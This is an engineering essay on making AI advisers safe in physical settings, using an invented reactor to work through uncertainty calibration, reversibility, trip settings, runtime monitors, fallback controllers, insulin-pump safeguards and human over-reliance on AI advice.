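| | Tasks completed | Steps with a request for help | Trials with a request for help |
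|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler method | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target almost exactly, but the robot asked for help in nearly every trial. The guarantee doesn't depend on a good language model, though the robot asks for help more often with a worse one. In a test of plans for a kitchen robot, GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain answer letters and still reached the target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model. The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out its plans. When the main model's plans ran on the real robot, 87% of the plans were correct but only 76% of the tasks succeeded.

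It also assumes that the person gives the right answer. That is reasonable when the question is which bowl the person meant, because the person knows, but much less so at the reactor, where the operator doesn't know any better than the adviser whether the temperature will peak at 88 or 91 °C. When the doubt is about the physics, the adviser should ask for a measurement, such as a laboratory test of the reagent's strength, or propose a smaller step.

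Later work supports the idea of acting on measured uncertainty. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) describes a real robot that could move obstacles or ask questions when it was unsure which object a person meant. In 70 trials, versions with an explicit uncertainty estimate did significantly better than versions that left the decision to GPT-5.1, which tended to choose the wrong object with high confidence. In *CAPEX* (2026), a robot corrects its model's stated confidence using the results of earlier attempts, then uses the corrected figure to decide how much of a plan to carry out before looking again. A reactor adviser could similarly recommend part of a feed increase and wait for the temperature to respond. But *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, which two of KnowNo's developers co-wrote, lists calibration in unfamiliar situations as an open challenge.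 It also raises the question of what "unfamiliar" can mean for a model trained on data from the whole internet.

### Writing the uncertainty for an operator

"Confidence: 95%" is almost useless to an operator, because it doesn't say what has a 95% chance of happening. A better entry for the step at 82 °C, with cool coolant, would be:

> The predicted peak is 86 °C. In 19 of 20 comparable steps, the peak was no more than 3 °C above the prediction, so this peak should be 89 °C or less. The step should be stopped at 90 °C. The 3 °C margin is based on 199 steps with this version of the adviser.

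This gives the uncertainty in degrees, the unit on the operator's screen, and puts it next to the limit. From "19 of 20", the operator can also see that about one step in 20 will go higher, so a peak of 89.5 °C is not a sign that the whole system has failed. The number of past steps shows how much evidence there is. Decimal places would suggest more precision than a sensor accurate to 0.5 °C can provide.

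When the adviser refuses an action, it should explain why and say what the operator can do instead. With warm coolant, the entry could read: "Do not raise the feed to 4.6 kg/min. With coolant at 19 °C, the peak could reach 91 °C, above the stop condition. A feed of 4.3 kg/min would keep the peak to 89 °C or less." If the adviser needs information, it should ask for something the operator can find out. KnowNo turns its remaining options into a question in ordinary language, and the reactor's adviser could similarly ask, "Has anyone tested the reagent that arrived this morning?" Asking "Are you sure?" would only invite the operator to click "yes". Such entries need to be tested with the plant's operators to find out whether they read them correctly and change their decisions as a result.

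## Reversibility and stop conditions

The operator of the invented reactor can withdraw the command to feed 4.6 kg/min in seconds, by turning the valve back. Turning the valve does nothing about the reagent already in the vessel, which keeps reacting. If the operator shuts the feed completely with 6 kg unreacted, and the cooling has failed, the contents still warm by

6 × 1,500 / (1,000 × 3) = 3 °C.

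With 12 kg, they warm by 6 °C. Most of that heat is released before anyone can do much about it. At a steady feed of 4.0 kg/min, 4 kg reacts each minute out of a stock of 6 kg. If the reaction slows in proportion to the reagent left, half the heat is released in about the first minute after the feed stops and 95% within four and a half minutes.

When the adviser is software, people can easily confuse withdrawing a command with undoing its effect, because software can return to an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can change course mid-task, distinguishes the agent's state from the state of the world. A program can always restore the agent's state by deleting the latest part of its context, but it can restore the world only in part. Restoring the agent can itself create a hazard. If a step changes the amount of unreacted reagent in a vessel, an adviser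 restored from a backup made before that step would still hold the old estimate. After any restart, the adviser should take fresh readings before it recommends anything.

Reversing a robot's motion does not always undo its effect on solid objects. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a cap that slips while a robot handles a vial. Moving the arm back to its earlier position leaves the cap where it slipped and the threads partly disengaged. The robot first has to keep the vial supported and check which of its assumptions about the vial and cap still hold, perhaps by looking again or probing gently.

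### A scale with the time available

A label such as "reversible" means little without two times: how long the effect takes to undo, and how long the plant can wait.

| Class | Example at the reactor | Time to undo the effect | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undone at once | Stir slightly faster | Seconds | Hours |
| Undone with delay or cost | Raise the feed to 4.6 kg/min | A little over ten minutes to return from 86 to 82 °C, with full cooling | 21 minutes if the cooling falls 25 kW short; under 5 minutes if it stops |
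| Not undone | Add a catalyst that speeds up the reaction | Never | Only the time before the addition |

The times available in the middle row come from the condition *T* + 0.5*m* ≤ 100, where *T* is the temperature in °C and *m* is the unreacted reagent in kilograms. At 86 °C and a feed rate of 4.6 kg/min, the vessel holds 6.9 kg of unreacted reagent, so the left side is 89.45, which leaves a margin of 10.55 °C. A cooling shortfall of 25 kW warms the vessel by 0.5 °C a minute, which leaves 21 minutes. Losing all the cooling warms it by 2.3 °C a minute. Once the available time runs out, even shutting off the feed may not keep the vessel below 100 °C.

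Going back to the old setting may not help either. If the cooling is 25 kW short at 4.6 kg/min, it is removing 90 kW, but the old feed of 4.0 kg/min gives off 100 kW. The vessel would keep warming, only more slowly, so the operator has to shut the feed instead. If the cooling stops, the vessel can't return to 82 °C, and the step belongs in the bottom row until the pumps run again. The class therefore depends on the state of the plant as well as the action, so the software should work it out again for each recommendation.

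Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed a finer scale of five classes for the digital tools that AI agents use. They say exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the power to write that state back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A reactor fails the second requirement because, however good its records are, nobody can return its contents to an earlier state such as 82 °C with 6 kg unreacted.

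Two of their rules carry over well. An action's class depends on whichever of its effects is hardest to undo, so the feed step does not count as quick to undo just because the valve is quick. An unclassified action gets the worst class until someone has examined it.

Their tests also show that even in software, an undo command often fails to reverse an action cleanly. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that another person had made since. One documented way of undoing a commit in the version-control program Git failed to restore a pending merge. People also disagree about which class an action belongs in. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft list, and 67 were stricter. He helped design the scale, so outsiders might disagree more. An action record should give the times and the reason for the class so that another engineer can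 check them.

### Insulin that nobody can take back

Automated insulin delivery is a real case with the same structure. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin lowers glucose to a dangerous level (hypoglycaemia). The pump can stop at once, but insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours. The amount still working, called *insulin on board*, corresponds to the unreacted reagent.

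A dose calculator has to subtract it. *AIDCare*, a proof of concept for AI-assisted diabetes care under a clinician's supervision, calculates a mealtime dose as

dose = min(*D*max, max(0, *C*/*R* + (*G* − *G*target)/*S* − *I*)),

where *C* is the carbohydrate in the meal, *R* the carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, *G* the glucose level, *S* the fall in glucose from one unit, *I* the insulin on board and *D*max a fixed ceiling. Take an invented patient who eats 60 g, with *R* = 10 g and *S* = 45 mg/dL, a glucose level of 200 mg/dL and a target of 110. The meal calls for 6 units and the correction for 2. With 3 units still working from an earlier dose, the answer is 5 units. Without the subtraction it would be 8, and the extra 3 units could lower glucose by a further 135 mg/dL, which is more than the whole target level.

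The subtraction is only as accurate as the estimate of *I*. *AIDCare* assumes that insulin wears off over three to four hours. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a statement by European and international diabetes associations, describes CamAPS FX, a system whose users can set the displayed duration anywhere between two and eight hours. The system's "active insulin" figure counts doses given through the calculator but leaves out what the algorithm delivers by itself, so a low figure does not mean there is little insulin in the body. Users get a more realistic picture of their active insulin by turning the phone sideways.

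Designers limit the dose in several ways. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* caps both the dose in each control cycle and its change from the previous one. If the AI's proposal exceeds either cap, a simple program replaces it with the nearest permitted dose. The study, which used virtual patients, states that this guarantees the caps but not a safe glucose level. Successive permitted doses can still add up to too much insulin. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* limits the total by suspending the infusion as the estimated insulin on board nears a ceiling. This is closer to what the reactor needs, because the danger there also comes from the accumulated amount.

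Suspending an insulin pump prevents further delivery but does not remove the insulin already given. According to *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian expert statement, suspension acts too slowly to treat hypoglycaemia, and most episodes in pregnancy occur one and a half to four hours after a mealtime dose. One system therefore suspends insulin when it predicts a glucose level of 80 mg/dL or lower within 30 minutes, or when the level has already reached 70 mg/dL. Even 30 minutes is short compared with the hours over which a dose acts. A person whose glucose is low needs fast-acting carbohydrate to counteract the insulin, and glucose can rebound too high if the pump stays off after the carbohydrate has worked. Counteracting a physical effect therefore requires another physical action, which must also be dosed correctly and can introduce new errors.

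### How machine learning defines reversibility

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, needed a definition because a robot that breaks itself can't go on learning. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that many learning methods assume the system can get from any state to any other, which is untrue of most physical systems. A skier can enter a valley that has no lift out. They call a way of exploring safe at level *δ* if there is a return plan such that, whenever someone recalls the system,

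P(the system gets back to its home state) ≥ *δ*.

A safe return plan must work in every situation the robot might be in. Having a different way back from each one isn't enough if the robot doesn't know which situation it faces. A similar problem arises in a chemical reactor, where a falling temperature could mean that the cooling has become stronger or that the reaction has stalled. Adding more feed may be right in the first case, but in the second it adds to a store of unreacted reagent. Until someone knows which is true, no return plan that involves adding reagent is safe.

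Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, measure reversibility by the best chance of returning within a set number of steps:

*φ*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = max P(back in state *s* within *K* steps, after action *a* in state *s*),

where the maximum covers every way of acting afterwards. An action is fully reversible if this chance is 1 with no limit on the steps. Calculating it exactly is usually too hard, so they estimate it from experience. A neural network sees two observations from the same run and guesses which came first. If it can guess confidently, as with a whole vase and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. If both orders are common, the change is probably reversible. The software can then penalise actions with low scores or refuse them.

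When applied to a plant, this method can wrongly rate a step as reversible because the pattern is familiar. The reactor's records contain many rises from 82 to 86 °C and many falls back, so the network would rate the step as reversible. If the amount of reagent were not among its inputs, the network would give the same rating with 12 kg in the vessel. The definition also does not restrict what happens before the return, so a vessel that reached 103 °C and then cooled to 82 °C would count as having returned.

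Strictly speaking, no reactor returns to an earlier state, because reagent has turned into product. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) avoids this problem by counting only the states that an action makes unreachable relative to a baseline, so reagent that would have reacted anyway doesn't count against the feed step. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes how to learn a quantity that tends to rise with irreversible changes. Grinsztajn and colleagues object that this method learns from random actions, which may miss important situations. Random actions would also be dangerous on a real reactor.

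Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, show a further gap between detecting irreversibility and preventing it. Their simulator can check estimates of irreversibility against the truth because it can save a state, search for a way back and then restore the state exactly. Methods based on the order of events fail on objects at rest, because a cube lying on the floor out of a robot's reach looks as unchanging as one resting safely on the table.

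They then built a shield that takes over when the estimated chance of return is low. In a navigation task with a trap, it cut the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to zero when the trap was small, but only from 89% to 88% when it was large. A shield with perfect knowledge always kept the robot out of the trap, but with the largest traps the robot never reached its goal. When a robot arm had to stop a cube from sliding off a table, the detector scored about 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the hardest setting, the cube fell in about 95% of runs with or without the shield, because the arm couldn't reach around in front of it. Similarly, even a perfect temperature forecast won't help an operator control the temperature if they have already shut the feed and have no other way to remove heat.

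Some methods assume a way to return to an earlier state, which physical systems often lack. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures in two simulated tasks after adding an operation that returns the program to an earlier state, but it leaves real-world equivalents to future work. Shaik and Venkataraman tested a method of this kind, and it too became trapped as the tasks became less reversible. Zhu and Cai observe that researchers studying AI agents in general often test recovery only in environments they can reset.

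For the reactor, the useful definition is narrower than any of these. A state is recoverable if shutting the feed will keep the vessel at or below 100 °C. The stop condition follows directly from this definition.

### Deriving the trip and the stop condition

The vessel goes on warming after the thermometer reaches the trip's setting. If *e* is the sensor error, *r* the rate of warming, *t* the delay before the feed actually stops and *m* the unreacted reagent, then the setting has to satisfy

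setting + *e* + *rt* + 0.5*m* ≤ 100.

The engineers allow 1 °C for sensor error, twice the stated accuracy, because the sensor can drift between calibrations. Reading the sensor and closing the valve take up to 2 minutes, during which the vessel warms by 0.5 °C a minute.

| | Trip, 6 kg unreacted | Trip, 12 kg unreacted | Stop condition, 6 kg unreacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 95 °C | 95 °C | 90 °C |
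| Sensor error | 1 °C | 1 °C | 1 °C |
| Warming during the delay | 1 °C | 1 °C | 1 °C |
| Residual heat | 3 °C | 6 °C | 3 °C |
| Highest temperature | 100 °C | 103 °C | 95 °C |

With 6 kg of unreacted reagent in the vessel, the trip keeps the temperature within the safety limit, but with no margin. Stopping at 90 °C avoids the need for the trip, which should be kept in reserve in case the ordinary stop fails. With 12 kg, the vessel can reach 103 °C even if the trip works perfectly. The protection therefore depends on the amount of unreacted reagent, which the trip does not measure.

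Allowing 2 °C for sensor error and trip delay lowers the earlier ceiling of 10 kg, which assumed a perfect sensor and an instant trip, to 6 kg. The adviser's validity range has to shrink accordingly. The recommended step exceeds the new ceiling, because at 4.6 kg/min the vessel holds 6.9 kg and could reach 100.45 °C after a trip. Before running the plant at that rate, the engineers could fit a faster valve that cuts the delay to one minute. This would reduce the allowance by half a degree and raise the ceiling to 7 kg, with the trip still set at 95 °C.

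A rise of 0.5 °C a minute corresponds to a cooling shortfall of 25 kW. If all the cooling stops at 4.0 kg/min, the vessel warms by 2 °C a minute. A two-minute delay then adds 4 °C instead of 1 °C, and the vessel can reach 103 °C with only 6 kg unreacted. A thermometer reacts too late to this fault, so the plant needs a second trip that shuts the feed when the coolant stops flowing, while the vessel is still near 86 °C. Even with a two-minute delay at 4.6 kg/min, the highest temperature would then be about 95 °C. The stop conditions should also include any rise faster than 0.5 °C a minute, because the 90 °C trip assumes the vessel warms no faster than that.

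The stopping distance that Or calculates for a warehouse robot is the same kind of sum. The braking part grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s raises the clear floor the robot needs from 0.95 to 2.6 m. A stop value worked out at one speed or feed rate may be wrong at another.

### Monitoring the adviser

The 90 °C stop responds to the vessel's temperature. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor for the AI and its surroundings, which might give a warning before the vessel starts to warm.

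| Monitor | What it checks | At the reactor | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs and surroundings are within the intended range | Vessel at 78–85 °C, in a familiar combination with the feed | Reagent 10% stronger than usual, which changes no input |
| Health | Whether the model's internal state suggests uncertainty or strain | Disagreement between several trained copies | Copies that agree because they learned from the same wrong data |
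| Behaviour | Whether the output stays within fixed bounds | Feed never above 4.8 kg/min | A feed of 4.6 kg/min when the cooling can remove only 110 kW |

Adelard warns that an environment monitor may have to enforce a narrower range of conditions than the AI could handle, because a simple program can't check the true range. Designers can sometimes change the surroundings instead, such as by installing lamps so that a camera always has enough light. Adelard also advises against relying heavily on detectors of unfamiliar data. It says health monitors are usually part of the AI or depend on its output, so they share its weaknesses, and their confidence values should not go into reliability calculations. It considers tight bounds on behaviour the easiest to check, but they give up some of the benefit of using AI.

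It also distinguishes the region where the system is safe from the region where the AI is effective, and expects normal operation to stay inside both. Leaving each region calls for a different response. At 77 °C, with little reagent in the vessel, the reactor is safe but the adviser is outside its tested range, so only the advice has to stop. At 90 °C, the feed has to stop, even if the adviser is still giving sensible answers.

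If a conventional program can judge a proposal, it can do so before anyone acts. Adelard suggests testing a planned sequence on a digital twin, a simulation of the plant. At the reactor, such a test could rule out a series of steps that would leave the vessel cold and full of reagent. The simulation needs its own cooling estimate.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A monitor needs a fallback to switch to. In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor watches the complex controller that runs the system and, near the edge of the safe region, switches to a simple controller that engineers have verified. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to Sha (2001) and mentions later uses in flight control and spacecraft. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The standard ASTM F3269 covers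 this approach for aircraft under the name *run-time assurance*. Engineers don't have to prove the complex controller correct. The architecture limits that controller's authority to conditions in which its safety assumptions hold, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

The difficult part is deciding when to switch, and each use needs its own rule. Switching when the system becomes unsafe is too late. The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. At the reactor, the simple controller shuts the feed and keeps the cooling and stirring on. After subtracting 2 °C for error and delay, the monitor must switch before

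*T* + 0.5*m* = 98.

With 6 kg unreacted, that happens at 95 °C, the trip's current setting. With 12 kg, it happens at 92 °C. This rule would protect an overfilled vessel, which the fixed trip cannot do. But the rule needs an estimate of the unreacted mass, *m*, which nobody can measure continuously, while the fixed trip needs only a thermometer. A careful operator would use both and keep the trip independent of the estimate.

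*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) examines a similar trade-off between a cautious boundary fixed in advance and one that the software recalculates for current conditions. The recalculated boundary kept the system safe in simulation with few interventions. Physical tests revealed effects missing from the model, so the researchers had to add a safety margin. The reactor's limit of 98 would need the same kind of correction if tests showed that the vessel kept warming for longer than the calculation allows.

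Simplex also needs independence between its parts. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that running copies of the same software leaves a system open to design faults that affect every copy, so the backup uses a different method. A different method doesn't help if both controllers read the same drifting thermometer. Because the reactor's adviser only gives advice, the monitor has to watch the vessel and the valve as well as the adviser's output. Checking only the adviser would miss the hazard created when an operator types 6.4 instead of 4.6.

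### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop button that cuts all power to the reactor would stop the feed, but also the cooling and stirring. The 6 kg of reagent would then react without either, possibly in one part of the vessel. The safe state in the action record is therefore "feed shut, cooling and stirring on", which needs its own power supply and coolant.

Even this state needs some control. With the feed off and the reaction finished, 120 kW of cooling chills the vessel by 2.4 °C a minute. Someone who restarts the feed 15 minutes later would add reagent to a vessel too cold to use it up. The cooling should hold the vessel at a working temperature, and the feed should stay locked until the vessel is warm enough.

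Some systems cannot safely stop at any moment. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice with a model helicopter who stays low enough to land safely if the engine is shut off. Shutting it off a few metres higher would wreck the helicopter. A safe state has to be reachable from wherever the stop might occur, and an action can make it unreachable. An adviser that recommends a climb should be able to rely on a safe way to end it, which for an aircraft means another manoeuvre rather than an engine shutdown.

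An insulin pump can't safely stop for long, because glucose rises without insulin. After 20 minutes without sensor readings, the Omnipod 5 system delivers no more than the background rate programmed in advance, according to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics. It returns to full automatic control when it receives a valid reading. This is a better safe state than trusting an old reading or stopping completely, though the background rate can still be too high for someone whose glucose is already falling.

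*Physical AI* recommends checking, before an action that cannot be usefully undone, that it is the right step, that its preconditions hold and that no resolvable doubts remain. For the catalyst at the reactor, that means testing the sample and confirming the amount before opening the container, because a stop condition that applies only afterwards would be of little use.

### False stops

Stopping when nothing is wrong can cause serious harm. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps, which could falsely detect a blockage and suspend insulin delivery. Delivery stayed off until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem by 28 October. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin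 pump malfunction* describes a separate fault that could stop delivery and cut the pump's connection to the glucose sensor and the phone app, so the user could lose insulin and a source of warning at the same time.

Whether a system should restart automatically after a stop depends on how long it can safely stay stopped and how soon someone will respond. Waiting for a person to restart it is sensible for the reactor, which can stay in its safe state for hours, but not for a sleeping patient who needs insulin.

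False stops at the reactor mostly reduce production, but they also affect safety indirectly, because operators who see many needless stops may start to override them. Of the 199 past steps used to calculate the adviser's error, about 1 in 50 peaked at least 4 °C above the prediction, enough to turn a forecast of 86 °C into a peak of 90 °C and trigger the stop. If all 200 recommendations in a year had that forecast, the stop would act about four times. Lowering the stop to 88 °C would cause more than 20 stops a year, most of them unnecessary. The calculation that gave 90 °C already includes the allowances, so lowering the stop by another 2 °C as a precaution would probably do more harm than good.

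More sensors can reduce false stops without moving the limit. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of causing a false trip in a given year, and a 1% chance of failing to signal when a trip is needed. If any one of three sensors can trip the plant, the chance of a false trip rises to about 3%. If a trip requires signals from two of the three, the chances of a false trip and a missed one both fall to about 0.03%. These figures assume that the sensors fail independently, so a shared calibration error would undo much of the gain.

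After any stop, someone has to decide when to resume. *Physical AI* recommends that recovery include changing whatever caused the failure, and that the robot ask for help if the cause remains unknown. At the reactor, a fall in temperature to 82 °C is not enough reason to restart, because whatever raised it to 90 °C may still be present. The restart check should cover the coolant flow, the reagent's strength and the amount still unreacted.

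### Testing that the stop works

Pressing a test button may show only that a relay clicks. A full test of the trip starts at the sensor, for example by putting it in a bath at 95 °C, and ends with a flow meter that shows no feed. The valve's position signal is not enough, because a worn valve can leak even when the signal shows it is shut. A leak of 0.2 kg/min gives off 5 kW once it reacts. Without cooling, that would warm the vessel by 6 °C in an hour, twice the rise from residual heat in the calculation.

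The test should also check that the valve closes within the two minutes assumed in the calculation. If it takes four minutes while the temperature rises 0.5 °C a minute, the temperature can reach 101 °C even though the trip worked. Engineers should repeat the test with a failed signal cable, with no air pressure at the valve and with an adviser that has stopped responding. In each case the feed should shut off, or an independent alarm should warn the operator that it can't.

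Engineers can safely check the residual heat during ordinary shutdowns. If 6 kg is unreacted when the feed stops, the coolant has to carry away about 9,000 kJ before the vessel settles at the same temperature. If it carries away 18,000 kJ, 12 kg was unreacted, and the trip would not have kept the vessel within the limit. The engineers have to correct for heat from the stirrer, losses through the walls, and any change in temperature, which accounts for 3,000 kJ per degree.

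How often to test the trip depends on how often it fails without anyone noticing. Suppose that happens once in 50 years on average. With a yearly test, a failure goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the trip is out of action 1% of the time. Testing every six months halves that to 0.5%, the level needed if the operator catches nine in ten dangerous recommendations. Testing can also cause a failure, for instance if a technician forgets to reconnect the sensor, so a second person should check the trip afterwards.

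The expected results of a test must come from outside the system being tested. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on their classification rules and all of them passed, but they point out that the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks showed only that the program followed them. Testing that the trip acts at 95 °C has the same limitation, because 95 °C is the setting someone entered. To find out whether it is low enough, engineers have to measure the sensor error, the delay, the rate of warming and the leftover heat, and recalculate the setting.

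## The person who accepts or rejects the recommendation

The calculation for the invented reactor's trip assumes that the operator catches 9 in 10 dangerous recommendations. An operator who approves everything would add no safety. Experiments with doctors and pilots give some idea of how realistic 9 in 10 is.

### Experiments on drug doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the reactor. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw a dose that supposedly came from an AI, and said whether they would stop a machine from giving it automatically. Each doctor saw six cases, and in two of them the supposed AI dose was dangerously high or low.

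The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would therefore have gone ahead. The abstract gives 92%, but that figure also counts doctors who only asked for a senior opinion.

Even 83% is probably optimistic for a working plant. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and one recommendation in three was bad, whereas an operator at the reactor would see a dangerous one only about once in five years.

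People can also improve on bad advice without rejecting it outright. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care doctors difficult written cases for which a panel of experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. The AI was a real model that had done better across 6,928 past patients than the doctors who treated them, but it tended to do worse on complex cases like these.

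| What the doctors saw | Best treatment chosen | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. When it was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as the same drug with a different amount of fluid. The study is therefore good evidence that doctors can repair weak advice. The evidence that the advice helped them is much weaker, because their advantage over unaided doctors was not statistically significant. They also moved towards the exact treatment the AI named about as much when it was poor as when it was good.

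### An experiment with pilots

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. In one scenario their destination had closed, and the software recommended Hanover without taking into account that heavy traffic was using up the airport's capacity. Six of the eight pilots who saw recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. The groups were so small that the 95% interval for the relative risk runs from slightly below 1 (where 1 means no difference) to 39.

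The pilots had no time pressure in this scenario, so haste does not explain the result. Two pilots in the recommendation group did think of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to reason for themselves.

Another version of the software gave no recommendations but marked possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. Four of eight pilots with that version overlooked the traffic, as did three of eight who had both the markings and the recommendations. Neither group's result differed significantly from that of pilots without AI. In a medical emergency, the pilots with both decided about 80 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, probably because they had already prepared a plan. The reactor's screen could show the spare cooling capacity all day, so an operator already knows it when a recommendation arrives.

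### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* means following advice when it is wrong. Researchers also call it *automation bias*, especially when people disregard information that contradicts the machine. *Under-reliance* means rejecting advice when it is right. The doctors in the simulated ward showed both.

Estimates of over-reliance vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' decisions, found automation bias in only about 7% of cases. Part of the difference may come from who takes part and why. The *Survey for Categorising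 Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own work. A company therefore has to measure how often its own reviewers catch wrong recommendations, rather than rely on the rate from a published experiment.

Adelard lists several causes of over-reliance. Users may assume that the AI works equally well everywhere, or that it has considered everything they can see. They may doubt their own ability, or they may have learned to trust the AI on easy cases or before conditions changed. At the reactor, an operator who has accepted 150 good recommendations in cool weather has learned little about how well the adviser performs when the coolant is warm.

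Under-reliance often starts with false alarms, or with early mistakes on tasks that users find simple. It can be more common than over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public both discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Under-reliance reduces the reactor's output, and it becomes a safety problem when the operator ignores a recommendation to cut the feed.

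### Why explanations do not reliably help

An explanation should expose bad reasoning, but only if people read it and can judge it. Half the doctors in the simulated ward wore working eye-trackers. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more when its dose was unsafe, but they didn't look at its explanations any more than usual. They also didn't look back more at the patient's chart or monitor, where they might have found out what was wrong.

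Showing evidence against the AI's recommendation on the same screen may not help either. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged which patients would need urgent care. When the AI was badly wrong, their performance collapsed, even when the explanatory data shown to them did not support its prediction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that explanations can raise trust in wrong advice.

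Adelard says an explanation is useful only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and that current methods do not meet this test. Suppose the adviser explains that 4.6 kg/min is safe "because the cooling can remove 125 kW". If the true figure is 110 kW, the explanation makes the mistake seem better justified. It helps only if the operator checks the 125 kW against a separate measurement.

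Training has limits too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial on diagnosis, not treatment, with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using large language models critically. Those who received wrong advice in three of six cases scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for those who received no deliberate errors. A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a statement of the model's general accuracy with a traffic-light warning for each case. Scores rose by 7.6 percentage points. The warnings came from three other language models, so advice could still get a green light if all three made the same error.

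### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that uses no machine learning. It exchanges signals with the other aircraft so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend.

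About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had switched off the visual conflict warning on his radar screen. It had also switched off the main telephone line, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. He did not know what TCAS had advised, because it sent its instructions only to the crews. German investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had acted against the TCAS instruction. They also found that the international and company rules on using TCAS were incomplete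 and partly contradictory.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says the opposite. A controller who learns of such an instruction must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over. A later software version, TCAS 7.1, is better at recognising when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending, and can reverse the instruction to the crew that is complying. This matters because a rule cannot guarantee that every crew will follow it. European rules required version 7.1 on new aircraft from 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015.

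### Whose instruction prevails

The aviation rule ranks TCAS above the controller because TCAS has fresher information about the two aircraft, its advice to one crew works best if the other crew complies, and there is no time to discuss it. These reasons don't apply to an AI adviser at a reactor. The operator may know about a failed pump or a new delivery of reagent that the adviser has no data on, and usually has minutes to decide.

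A workable order for the reactor would be:

1. The trip overrides everyone, and no operator can switch it off to carry out a recommendation.
2. An instruction to shut the feed, from any person or from the adviser, overrides any instruction to keep it running.
3. The operator's decision on the feed rate overrides the adviser's.

The second rule works because shutting the feed puts the reactor in a safe state. Two aircraft have no equivalent, so pilots need a rule that settles whether to climb or descend. The engineers should settle the order of precedence before the plant starts. Everyone who can give an instruction should also see which instruction is in force, or a supervisor could repeat the Zurich controller's mistake by telephone.

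### What an effective check needs

| Need | At the reactor | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several minutes to check coolant flow, both thermometers and unreacted reagent | Operators accept most recommendations within seconds |
| Independent information | A cooling measurement that does not come from the adviser | The only figures on the screen are the adviser's |
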